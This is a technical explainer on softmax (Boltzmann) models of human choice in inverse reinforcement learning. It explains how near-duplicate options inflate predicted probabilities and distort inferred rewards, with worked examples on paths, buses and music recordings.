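# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice and the over-weighting of crowded behaviours in reward inference

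## Inferring a reward from behaviour with the softmax model of choice

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do. A reward function represents these wants by giving higher numbers to behaviour the person likes better. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations of a task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for behaviour assumed to be optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a practical reason to solve it. An engineer may struggle to write down exactly how the aims of a task such as driving trade off against each other, but can easily watch somebody drive.

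A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person actually produced. Features are the measured properties of a trajectory that its reward depends on, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning the reward means learning the weights.

People do not always take the best option, so the analyst also needs a model of how wants produce choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. The formula counts every available behaviour as a separate option, so when one kind of behaviour comes in many near-identical versions, the model overestimates how often people choose that kind. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out this weakness in 1960, and it has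 since turned up in robotics and in the training of language models.

### From one observed choice to a distribution over rewards

Behaviour rarely settles on a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four states in which a high reward on any one of three different states would account for the same policy. They conclude that the analyst should keep a probability distribution over reward functions and revise it as evidence arrives. The distribution before the evidence is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the products to add up to one, and the result is the posterior:

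posterior(R) = likelihood(behaviour given R) × prior(R) / total over all candidate R

The prior can carry real information. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an analyst who knows nothing, and one that peaks at zero for problems where most states probably carry no reward. The likelihood is where the choice model comes in. For a person choosing one option o from a choice set, the Boltzmann model is

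P(o) = exp(β R(o)) / Σ exp(β R(o′))

where the sum in the denominator, the normaliser, runs over every option o′ in the choice set, and β is the rationality parameter.

Suppose a person has to cross a room with a laptop on a table in the middle. A short path brushes the table, and a wide path keeps clear of it. The short path has length 1 and closeness 1 to the laptop, while the wide path has length 2 and closeness 0. The analyst considers two reward functions. One describes a hurried person, who loses 2 points per unit of length and 1 per unit of closeness. The other describes a cautious person, who loses 1 point per unit of length and 3 per unit of closeness. The analyst at first thinks the two equally likely, sets β to 1, and then sees the person take the wide path.

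| | Hurried | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward of short path | −3 | −4 |
| Reward of wide path | −4 | −2 |
| Softmax probability of wide path | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Posterior after one wide path | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Posterior after two wide paths | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The fifth row comes from dividing 0.5 × 0.88 by the sum of 0.5 × 0.88 and 0.5 × 0.27. The last row repeats the step with the fifth row as the new prior, which is valid if the two walks are independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir get this independence by assuming that the person's policy does not change over time. An analyst who wants a single estimate can take the posterior-weighted average of the candidates, which minimises the expected squared error. After one walk, this average has weights of about 1.2 on length and 2.5 on closeness.

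*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard likelihood, leaves out the environment's transition probabilities. They are the same under every candidate reward, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. The normaliser of the choice model does not cancel, because it contains the rewards and so differs between candidates. In the table, it is e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ for the hurried reward and e⁻⁴ + e⁻² for the cautious one. Because the normaliser sums over the choice set, the posterior depends on which options the analyst includes.

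### What beta does, and why it has no scale of its own

At β = 0, every option has the same probability whatever its reward. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. In the example, β = 0 would give the wide path a probability of 0.5 under both candidates, and the analyst would learn nothing from the walk. At β = 5, the same walk would raise the posterior for the cautious reward to 0.99. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of the parameter as how confident the analyst is in the person's ability to choose well.

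According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), researchers in practice treat β as a single fixed number that stands for the overall noisiness of human feedback. This accounts for only some of the reasons a person might not take the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a Boltzmann model with a fixed β represents an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. Someone who tries both paths to find out which is better may leave the same record as someone with a weak preference, but the softmax model can only represent the weak preference.

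An analyst cannot infer β from choices separately from the scale of the rewards, because the formula contains β and R only as a product. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. For example, the better of two options has a probability of 0.88 whether the reward gap is 1 and β is 2, or the gap is 2 and β is 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that a claim about the right value of β is empty until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards. Many authors set β to 1, so that the size of the reward differences alone determines how strongly choices favour the better option. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Choices therefore provide information only about differences in reward, measured in units of the person's own noise.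 An analyst who fixes the reward scale in advance and then picks the wrong β will misjudge how strong the preferences are.

### Luce's axiom and the exponential

There are two standard ways to derive the exponential. The older one starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. This property is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a person picks coffee, tea and milk with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the milk runs out, coffee and tea must keep their ratio of five to three, so their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375.

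A general formula follows quickly. Choose one option as a reference, and let v(a) be the ratio of a's probability to the reference's. By the axiom this number is the same on every menu. Since the probabilities on a menu must add up to one,

P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

with the sum over the options b on the menu. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, states the result in both directions: choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when such numbers v exist, and the probabilities determine the v values up to a common multiplier.

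So far v can be any positive number, and nothing connects it to reward. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, make the connection by assuming that desirability is an exponential function of reward. Pitis derives it from a stronger version of IIA, in which the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose that an option one unit better than another is three times as likely, and consider options worth 2, 1 and 0. The first is three times as likely as the second, and the second three times as likely as the third, so the first must be nine times as likely as the third. A gap of two units therefore gives a ratio of nine, and a gap of half a unit gives √3. In general, if ψ(d) is the ratio for a gap of d, consistency requires

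ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

and the only strictly increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In the example β is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

The argument needs at least three options. With only two, there is no chain of ratios to keep consistent, and, as Pitis notes, IIA does not determine the exponential form. This matters for human feedback on language models, where people often compare just two answers at a time.

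According to a tribute on Decision Science News, Luce offered his axiom as an elegantly simple theory of choice with testable consequences, not as the correct one, and deliberately left out the similarity of items. Later psychologists added similarity back, but roboticists adopted the simpler version.

### Reward plus Gumbel noise

The other derivation starts from L. L. Thurstone's 1927 theory, in which each option produces a momentary impression equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the largest impression. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. If the noise terms are instead independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e⁻ˣ), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax.

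Yellott, who calls this distribution the double exponential and credits the result to Holman and Marley, has a short proof. Write the value of option i as uᵢ and let vᵢ = exp(uᵢ). A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time Yᵢ with mean one, so the impression of option i equals log(vᵢ/Yᵢ). The largest impression belongs to the option with the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ. But Yᵢ/vᵢ is itself a waiting time, for an event that happens at rate vᵢ. The choice has become a race between alarm clocks, each ringing at its own rate, and the chance that clock i rings first is its share of the total rate:

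P(i) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

Setting uᵢ = βR(i) gives the Boltzmann model. The person then maximises R(i) plus Gumbel noise with spread proportional to 1/β, so a small β means noisy choices.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, reaches the same formula for a population. Each agent's utility is a weighted sum of known attributes plus a Gumbel term that the analyst does not see, and the analyst recovers the weights by logistic regression on the observed choices. The randomness can then come from differences between people rather than from mistakes, and an analyst cannot use the formula to determine which of the two produced the data.

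Choices between two options provide little evidence about the shape of the noise. Yellott reports that Luce found Thurstone's normal model and the choice axiom almost indistinguishable on pairs, and shows that distributions other than the Gumbel can also reproduce the axiom's pair probabilities exactly. When people also choose among three options, the Gumbel is the only independent noise distribution consistent with the axiom.

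Yellott also found a weaker condition, concerning duplicate options, that leads to the same result. Suppose we offer someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then offer k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Within Thurstone's framework of independent noise, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. Softmax therefore meets the condition when every option has the same number of copies, since k cancels from the fraction. But when one kind of option has more copies than the others, its total probability rises, because each copy gets its own independent draw of noise and so adds another chance of a high draw. For two nearly identical paths, this independence is hard to believe, because a passing whim in favour of one would favour the other just as much.

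### Softmax as a norm for agents

Pitis's paper, from July 2026, gives softmax a different foundation. He starts from a conflict between randomised choice and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference over gambles, which values a gamble at the weighted average of its outcomes. But reinforcement learning researchers who use softmax policies commonly add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and this lifts the value above the average. Pitis resolves the conflict by treating chance and choice separately. He applies expected utility only to randomness in the environment, for an agent that follows a fixed plan, and requires that agent's preferences to stay consistent over time. Where the agent itself selects an action, he imposes two other conditions, monotonicity and IIA. Monotonicity means that better actions get higher probability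 and that improving an action never lowers the value of the menu. IIA applies both to the choice probabilities, in the form given above, and to the value of the menu. The second application, which is new, requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

An agent that has at least three actions and discounts the future meets these conditions if and only if, for some positive β, it chooses by softmax and values each menu at (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward it can expect after an action. This value equals the average Q under the softmax policy plus the entropy divided by β, so the entropy bonus follows from the conditions, whereas earlier work added it by assumption. Applying the same value backwards from later states to earlier ones gives the "soft" Bellman equation that many learning algorithms use. Pitis acknowledges that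 the value form of IIA is a strong assumption and that the result depends heavily on it. The axioms also do not determine β.

Pitis uses the axioms prescriptively, to constrain what an artificial agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to model people. The theorem is therefore a reason to build an agent that chooses by softmax, but not evidence that people choose that way. Pitis also lists earlier derivations of the same formula from choice theory, random utility and information theory, and takes their convergence as a sign that the formula is structurally important. The convergence is weaker support for IIA in people than it looks, because several of the derivations assume IIA. Pitis also names similar options as the main case where IIA fails, a problem economists know from an old example about buses.

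### Two paths round an obstacle, then four

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small example. A person has to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. One path goes to the left and one to the right, and the two are equally good. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. Now put two more paths on the right, close copies of the first and just as good. The choice set has four options with the same reward R, so the probability of going left is

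exp(βR) / (4 exp(βR)) = 0.25

and the probability of going right, by one path or another, has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Nothing has happened to the left path, and the person has gained no new kind of route.

The left path and the original right path are equally likely on both menus, as IIA requires, and the extra probability on the right comes from counting each copy as a separate option. Changing β doesn't fix the prediction, because β cancels whenever the rewards are equal. Pitis's measure of the value of a menu also rises when copies are added. With β at 1 and all four rewards at zero, it doubles from log 2 to log 4, although a person who sees only "left" and "right" still has two things to choose between.

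## Writing the likelihood over whole trajectories or single actions

The example of the four paths treats a walk across the room as a single choice, but the person makes a choice at every turn. The analyst can apply the softmax to complete trajectories, or apply it to each action and multiply the probabilities along the walk. The exponential formula is the same either way, but the probability of a given walk can differ, and so can the effect of near-duplicates.

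### Scoring one action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir take as evidence a list of states, each paired with the action the person took there. They score an action by its optimal action value Q*(s, a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The likelihood of the action is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product over its steps. An analyst can therefore learn from scattered actions, without seeing any walk from start to finish.

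Every candidate reward has its own Q*, so the analyst has to solve a planning problem for each one. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by moving through the candidates in small steps. The best policy usually changes little between neighbouring candidates, so a few rounds of revision are enough to update it. Their formula for the posterior combines the normalisers into a single constant, and their proof that the method converges quickly omits this constant. An exact calculation, however, has to keep the normalisers for each candidate.

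### Matching the average features of the demonstrations

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the softmax to complete paths and derived it without a theory of human error. They started from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the model's paths should have the same features, on average, as the demonstrated ones. If reward is a weighted sum of features, a model that meets this condition earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

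Many distributions can meet the condition. In the example of the table with the laptop, the short path has length 1 and closeness 1, and the wide path has length 2 and closeness 0. We can add a middle path with length 1.5 and closeness 0.5. If the person's walks average 1.5 in length and 0.5 in closeness, the person may be taking the middle path every time, alternating between the outer two, or mixing all three.

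Ziebart and colleagues choose among these distributions by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even distribution that fits the known facts. Here it gives each path a probability of one third. In general, the task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) over trajectories τ, subject to two constraints:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = observed feature averages, and Σ P(τ) = 1

where f(τ) is the list of τ's features. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and a multiplier η to the second constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

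−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where Z is the normaliser. This is the Boltzmann model again, with θ·f(τ) as the reward and β absorbed into the weights. If the walks past the laptop had averaged 1.7 in length and 0.3 in closeness, the short, middle and wide paths would have probabilities of about 15%, 29% and 55%. Each extra half unit of length, with the matching gain in distance from the laptop, makes a path 1.9 times as likely.

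The weights that satisfy the constraints also make the demonstrations most probable. An analyst can find them by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, whose gradient is the observed feature averages minus the averages the model predicts. If the model's paths are shorter on average than the demonstrated ones, the next step raises the weight on length. When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

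The most even distribution depends on what the analyst counts as separate outcomes. The principle of maximum entropy does not determine whether to list two paths round the obstacle or four.

### The soft Bellman recursion

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can list every route through a city. Ziebart and colleagues compute the distribution by working backwards from the goal. The goal has weight 1. When outcomes are certain, an action's weight is its exponentiated reward times the weight of the state it leads to, and a state's weight is the sum of the weights of its actions. Taking logarithms and writing β explicitly gives

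Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The second line is the "soft" counterpart of the Bellman equation from ordinary planning, which sets V(s) to the largest Q. If we multiply the action probabilities along a path, each V cancels against the next one, leaving exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(β V(start)). The product is exactly the softmax over complete paths. The recursion needs a manageable set of states, so for a robot arm moving through continuous space, analysts often estimate the normaliser from sampled trajectories.

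The trajectory model can therefore also describe choices one action at a time, but it calculates future value differently from Ramachandran and Amir's model. Their Q* is the value of an action if the person chooses perfectly on every later turn, even though they may err on this one. The soft recursion applies the same noisy choice to the later turns.

This difference is where crowding enters. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, notes that, with β at 1, the soft value of a state lies between the value of its best action and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The upper limit applies when all the actions are equally good. With n continuations worth q each,

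V(s) = (1/β) log(n exp(βq)) = q + (log n)/β

At β = 1, three equal continuations add 1.10 to the value of the state before them. At β = 5 they add only 0.22, but the choice formula multiplies this bonus by β, so the odds of turning towards them triple in both cases. The bonuses add up over successive forks. Ten forks with two equally good branches each produce 1,024 paths and, at β = 1, add 6.9 to the value of the first state.

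### The same four paths in different trees

The models can disagree substantially about the four paths round the obstacle, even though all four have the same reward R. Suppose the person first turns left or right, and the three right-hand paths separate only after that turn. In ordinary planning, both turns are worth R, so the action-level model gives the left path a probability of 1/2 and each right-hand path 1/6. In the soft recursion, the right turn is worth R + (log 3)/β, so its probability is 3/4, and each of the four paths gets 1/4.

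If all four paths separate at the start, both models give each one a probability of 1/4. In a different tree, the action-level model can give the left path less than 1/4. Suppose one right-hand path separates immediately, while the other two share a stretch with the left path before all three separate. The left path then gets half of the probability at the first fork and a third of that at the second, or 1/6.

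| How the paths separate | Left path, action-level model | Left path, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, then three right-hand paths | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All four at the start | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One right-hand path first, then the other three paths | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Ziebart and colleagues objected to action-level models because of this dependence on the tree. In their example, three routes from A to B are equally good, but the action-level model assigns 50% to one and 25% to each of the others. On the return trip from B to A, the forks come in a different order and the probabilities change, although the roads are the same. This happens because the model divides probability separately at each fork and never directly compares a path with those that branched off earlier. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on conditional random fields, a family of models for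 labelling sequences.

Label bias can even make a worse path more likely than a better one. Suppose β is 1, the left path is worth 0, and the right turn leads to two paths worth 0.5 each. The action-level model gives the right turn a probability of 0.62, so each of the two better paths gets 0.31, while the left path gets 0.38. The trajectory model gives 0.38 to each of the better paths and 0.23 to the left one.

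Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. The models then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination. On average, the most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route under the trajectory model and 77.3% under the action-level model. The route with the highest total reward learned by the action-level model shared 77.7%. A model that picked the fastest route reached 72.4%.

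The trajectory model had a clearer advantage in the probabilities it gave to the drivers' paths. Its average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-level model, so it made a typical path about 2.9 times as probable. This is evidence for the trajectory model on these roads, but it does not show that label bias caused the difference. Ziebart and colleagues also trained their model on a limited class of reasonably good paths, partly to exclude routes that go round in circles, so the test does not measure how well the model would do with a normaliser that counted every variant of a route.

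Route choice is still a major use of these methods. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps application that learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. It is the largest published application they know of. Transport researchers use the soft recursion for road networks and call it recursive logit.

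The trajectory model solves the problem of the tree by making probability depend on the number of paths. Ziebart and colleagues take it as obvious that three equally good routes should be equally likely, which is reasonable if the routes run through different parts of a city. But if two of them differ only by a detour round one block, a driver may think of them as one, and the 50/25/25 split could be closer to what drivers do. The number of paths also depends on the analyst's map. A finer grid creates many more paths across the same floor, and adds more in open areas than in narrow passages.

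The action-level model gives the plausible answer of 1/2 in the first tree only because the fork happens to group the three near-duplicates together. In the third tree it does worse than the trajectory model. Neither formula includes a measure of how similar two paths are, so choosing between trajectories and actions cannot by itself solve the crowding problem.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

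So far each action has led to a known next state. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied a path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it. They presented this as an approximation for problems where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other problems, its predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 0 and another to +2 or −2 with equal chance. With β at 1, the first door has weight 1 and the second has weight ½e² + ½e⁻², or about 3.8, so the formula predicts that the person will gamble 79% of the time. Both doors have an average reward of 0, but the formula averages exponentiated rewards, so the +2 outcome counts for far more than the −2 outcome.

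Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the difficulty to the order in which the person learns things. Someone choosing a door does not yet know what is behind it, so the outcome cannot influence the choice. Ordinary conditional entropy treats all the states as known in advance. Their replacement, causal entropy, adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that point. Maximising it while still matching the average features changes one line of the recursion:

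Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states. Both doors now have a value of 0, so the person opens each door half the time. When outcomes are certain, there is nothing to average, so the model is the same as the 2008 model. Replacing the soft value with the largest Q gives value iteration, a standard planning algorithm.

The 2010 paper also shows that the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest possible worst-case log loss when predicting a person's actions, where the worst case is taken over all behaviours with the observed feature averages. This guarantee applies to the actions as the analyst has defined them, so it does not protect against counting the same action several times.

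With causal entropy, only branches that the person controls add a crowding bonus. Each of the three right-hand paths has reward R, so turning right is worth R + (log 3)/β if the person then chooses the path, but only R if chance determines it.

### The equivalence with dynamic discrete choice

Economists developed the same model separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice. They use it to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as which job offers workers accept. In their version, each action's reward gets a new random term at every step, which the person sees and the analyst does not. The person plans ahead knowing that more random terms will arrive later.

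Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the random terms are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero. The maximum-entropy agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices, and its optimal value at a state is the soft value V. The economists' agent sees the random terms before taking the best action, and the expected value of that action is also V. Both agents therefore have the same recursion, action probabilities and distribution over observed trajectories. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, call the equivalence a folk theorem and credit Ermon and colleagues with first observing it in 2015. As with single choices, we cannot tell from the data which model is true of a person.

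In the economists' version, the crowding bonus comes from choosing the best of several independent noise draws. The expected maximum of n independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale 1/β is (log n)/β. A person approaching three right-hand paths expects a separate draw for each and plans to take the best one, which makes turning right seem more valuable. This expectation is unreasonable when the paths are near-duplicates, so the assumption of independent noise distorts even the earlier choice to turn right.

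Economists usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. If the three right-hand paths separate one step after the first turn, their bonus at that turn is γ(log 3)/β. With γ at 0.9 and the four paths otherwise equal in value, the probability of going left rises from 0.25 to 0.27. With discounting, the V terms also no longer cancel when we multiply the action probabilities along a path. The discounted soft recursion is therefore not a softmax over the discounted rewards of whole trajectories, though it is still a consistent model of behaviour.

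According to Kang and colleagues, economists want the exact reward function, so that they can predict what people would do under a new policy, while IRL researchers usually accept any reward compatible with the behaviour. Recovering the exact function requires an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action in every state. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe what remains undetermined without it. For any function c of the state, an analyst can add c(s) to the reward of every action in s and subtract γ times the expected c of the next state, and the predicted behaviour stays the same. If there is no discounting and each action has only one possible outcome, these changes cancel along a path, except at its two ends. All paths from the same start to the same goal then gain or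 lose the same amount, so the choices still determine the differences in reward between them, provided that the choice model is correct.

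## How crowded options distort predictions and inferred rewards, and how to test for it

Debreu made his 1960 objection in a review of the book that set out Luce's axiom. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes his example, in which a listener chooses among a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/5 when it is offered with either Beethoven recording, and picks each Beethoven recording half of the time when only those two are offered.

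By the axiom, the Debussy must stay 1.5 times as likely as each Beethoven when all three records are available. The probabilities are then in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so the Debussy gets 3/7 and the two Beethovens together get 4/7. This means the listener is more likely to choose Debussy when the shop stocks one version of the symphony, but Beethoven when it stocks two. It seems more natural that the Debussy would keep its 3/5 and each Beethoven would get 1/5. Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, describe a 1963 experiment on such choices, and Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have supported the more natural split.

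Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit models*, present the better-known version of the objection, in which a car and a bus take equally long to reach the same place. Softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If some of the buses are red and the rest are blue, and the analyst lists the colours separately, the car's probability falls to 1/3.

In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden used a pony and two bicycles to show that the problem is not limited to Boltzmann models. In his example, people are indifferent on average between a pony and a bicycle, and regard two bicycles of different colours as equivalent. They differ mostly in whether they like animals or machines, so someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. Adding the second bicycle should therefore leave the pony's probability at 1/2. But every pair of options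 splits evenly, so any model that uses only the options' average values must give each of the three a probability of 1/3. Replacing the Gumbel noise with independent normal noise, for example, does not help. The model needs some information about which options resemble each other.

### Too much probability and too little reward

Crowding makes softmax give a cluster of options too much probability when the analyst predicts behaviour from known rewards, and too little reward when the analyst infers rewards from observed behaviour.

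The four paths round the obstacle show both. With equal rewards, softmax predicts that 75% of people will go right. Suppose that people actually split evenly between left and right, because they regard the three right-hand paths as one. An analyst who sets β to 1 and fits softmax to the four paths then needs rewards L and R for which

exp(L) / (exp(L) + 3 exp(R)) = 1/2

which gives exp(L − R) = 3, and so L − R = ln 3, or about 1.1. The analyst concludes that people prefer the left path, although they like both sides equally. More generally, if people treat n near-duplicates as one option, the fitted reward of each is too low by (ln n)/β relative to an option with no duplicates. At β = 1, ten copies cost 2.3 units of reward and a hundred copies cost 4.6.

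If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error distorts the inferred weights. In the laptop example, suppose a person loses one point per unit of length and one per unit of closeness. The short path (length 1, closeness 1) and the wide path (length 2, closeness 0) are both worth −2, so the person takes each half of the time. Now suppose the analyst already knows the weight on length but uses a choice set with three versions of the wide path. The model can then explain the even split only if the short path is worth about 1.1 more than the wide one, so the analyst infers a weight of about +0.1 on closeness rather than −1 and concludes that the person slightly enjoys passing close to the laptop.

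On the menu that produced the data, the two errors cancel. With L − R at ln 3, softmax predicts that half of the people will go left round the obstacle, as they do, so checking the fitted model against held-out demonstrations will reveal nothing wrong. The error appears when the menu changes or the reward is used differently. If two of the right-hand paths close, the fitted model predicts that 75% of people will go left, but they still split evenly. A robot that simply maximises the inferred reward will go left every time, even though the person it acts for has no preference between left and right.

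### Putting a weight on each option

It helps to write the choice models in one form, with an option weight w(o) that multiplies each exponentiated reward:

P(o) = w(o) exp(βR(o)) / Σ w(o′) exp(βR(o′))

The Boltzmann model sets every weight to 1. Suppose that the options fall into clusters, and that all the options in a cluster have the same features and therefore the same reward. Adding up the probabilities within cluster c gives

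P(c) = W(c) exp(βR(c)) / Σ W(c′) exp(βR(c′))

where W(c) is the sum of the option weights in the cluster. In the Boltzmann model, W(c) is the number of options in the cluster. A duplicate-proof model gives each option a weight of one divided by the size of its cluster, so that W(c) is 1 for every cluster. In both models, we can think of the person as first choosing a cluster and then picking one of its members at random. The models differ only in how much a cluster's size affects the first step.

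Weights also appear in a common version of softmax for artificial agents, which penalises an agent for departing from a reference policy. Pitis shows that the option weights in this version are the reference policy's own probabilities. If the analyst fixes such weights in advance, IIA still holds. IIA fails with the duplicate-proof weights because they depend on the menu, so that adding a second red bus halves the weight of the first.

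Equal cluster weights are the right standard only if the person treats the members of a cluster as one option. For a listener who cares a great deal about conductors, the three records are separate options, and equal weights would give Beethoven too little probability. The comparisons below take equal weights as correct to measure the Boltzmann model's error when the options are true duplicates.

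### How the normaliser distorts an update

Suppose the analyst is deciding between two candidate reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and sees the person choose an option in cluster c. Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(β(R₁(c) − R₂(c))) × Z₂ / Z₁

where the odds are those of R₁ against R₂, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the normalisers under the two candidates. The weight of the chosen option does not appear, because it is the same under both candidates and cancels. Which member of the cluster the person picked does not matter either.

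Crowding can affect the update only through Z₂/Z₁. The Boltzmann model gives an uncrowded path a low probability, but this alone does not explain the error, because a probability that is lower by the same factor under every candidate favours none of them.

This example uses the same four paths, with β at 1 and two candidate reward functions that are equally likely at first. The first gives the left path a reward of 1 and each right-hand path 0, and the second swaps these values.

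| | Boltzmann weights | Equal cluster weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going left if left is better | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Probability of going left if right is better | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Odds that left is better, after a left demonstration | 4.35 | 2.72 |
| Odds that right is better, after a right demonstration | 1.70 | 2.72 |

With equal cluster weights, the normaliser is e + 1 whichever side is better, so the update depends only on the reward gap, and a demonstration on either side multiplies the odds that its side is better by e, or 2.72. With Boltzmann weights, the normaliser is e + 3, or 5.72, if left is better and 1 + 3e, or 9.15, if right is better, which is 1.60 times as large. A left demonstration then multiplies the odds that left is better by 2.72 × 1.60, or 4.35, and a right demonstration multiplies the odds that right is better by 2.72 / 1.60, or 1.70. The analyst therefore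 learns too much from the uncrowded side and too little from the crowded one. Bobu and colleagues describe the same pattern in terms of how densely other trajectories surround the demonstration.

The distortion grows with the number of copies. With ten right-hand paths, a left demonstration gives odds of 6.02 and a right demonstration gives 1.23. With a hundred, the figures are 7.22 and 1.02, so the analyst learns almost nothing from watching someone go right.

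More demonstrations do not correct the error. If a person walks once on each side, the analyst should remain undecided, and this is what happens with equal cluster weights. With Boltzmann weights and three right-hand paths, the same two walks give odds of 2.56 to 1 that the person prefers the left. Five walks on each side raise the odds to about 111 to 1, so the analyst is 99% sure that a person who went each way equally often prefers the left.

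### When a sparse demonstration teaches too little

A simple rule determines the direction of the error. Adding a copy of an option to the Boltzmann model's choice set multiplies each candidate's normaliser by 1 + P(o), where P(o) is the probability of that option under the candidate before the addition. The odds of R₁ against R₂ are therefore multiplied by

(1 + P₂(o)) / (1 + P₁(o))

Each extra copy of an option shifts the posterior away from the candidate rewards that make that option likely, whatever the person did. For example, adding right-hand paths lowers the posterior probability of the reward that favours going right, even when the demonstration went right.

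The Boltzmann model over-learns from an uncrowded demonstration when the candidate reward that best explains the demonstration makes the crowded options less likely than the rival candidate does. This condition always holds with two clusters, because a candidate that makes one more likely must make the other less likely. With more than two, it is common but not guaranteed, since a reward that favours an unusual path often disfavours the usual ones.

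Suppose a person can cross a park by a narrow footpath beside a lake, over a lakeside lawn, or by a road. The analyst lists ten nearly identical routes over the lawn and considers two hypotheses, that the person likes the lake or that the person likes the road.

| Cluster | Number of paths | Reward if the person likes the lake | Reward if the person likes the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 1 | 2 | 0 |
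| Lawn | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Road | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the person takes the footpath and β is 1, the odds that they like the lake are 4.40 with equal cluster weights but only 1.65 with Boltzmann weights. The footpath is as uncrowded as the left path in the earlier example, but this time Boltzmann weights make the inference too weak. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who likes the lake would probably be somewhere on the lawn, so taking the footpath is weak evidence that they like the lake.

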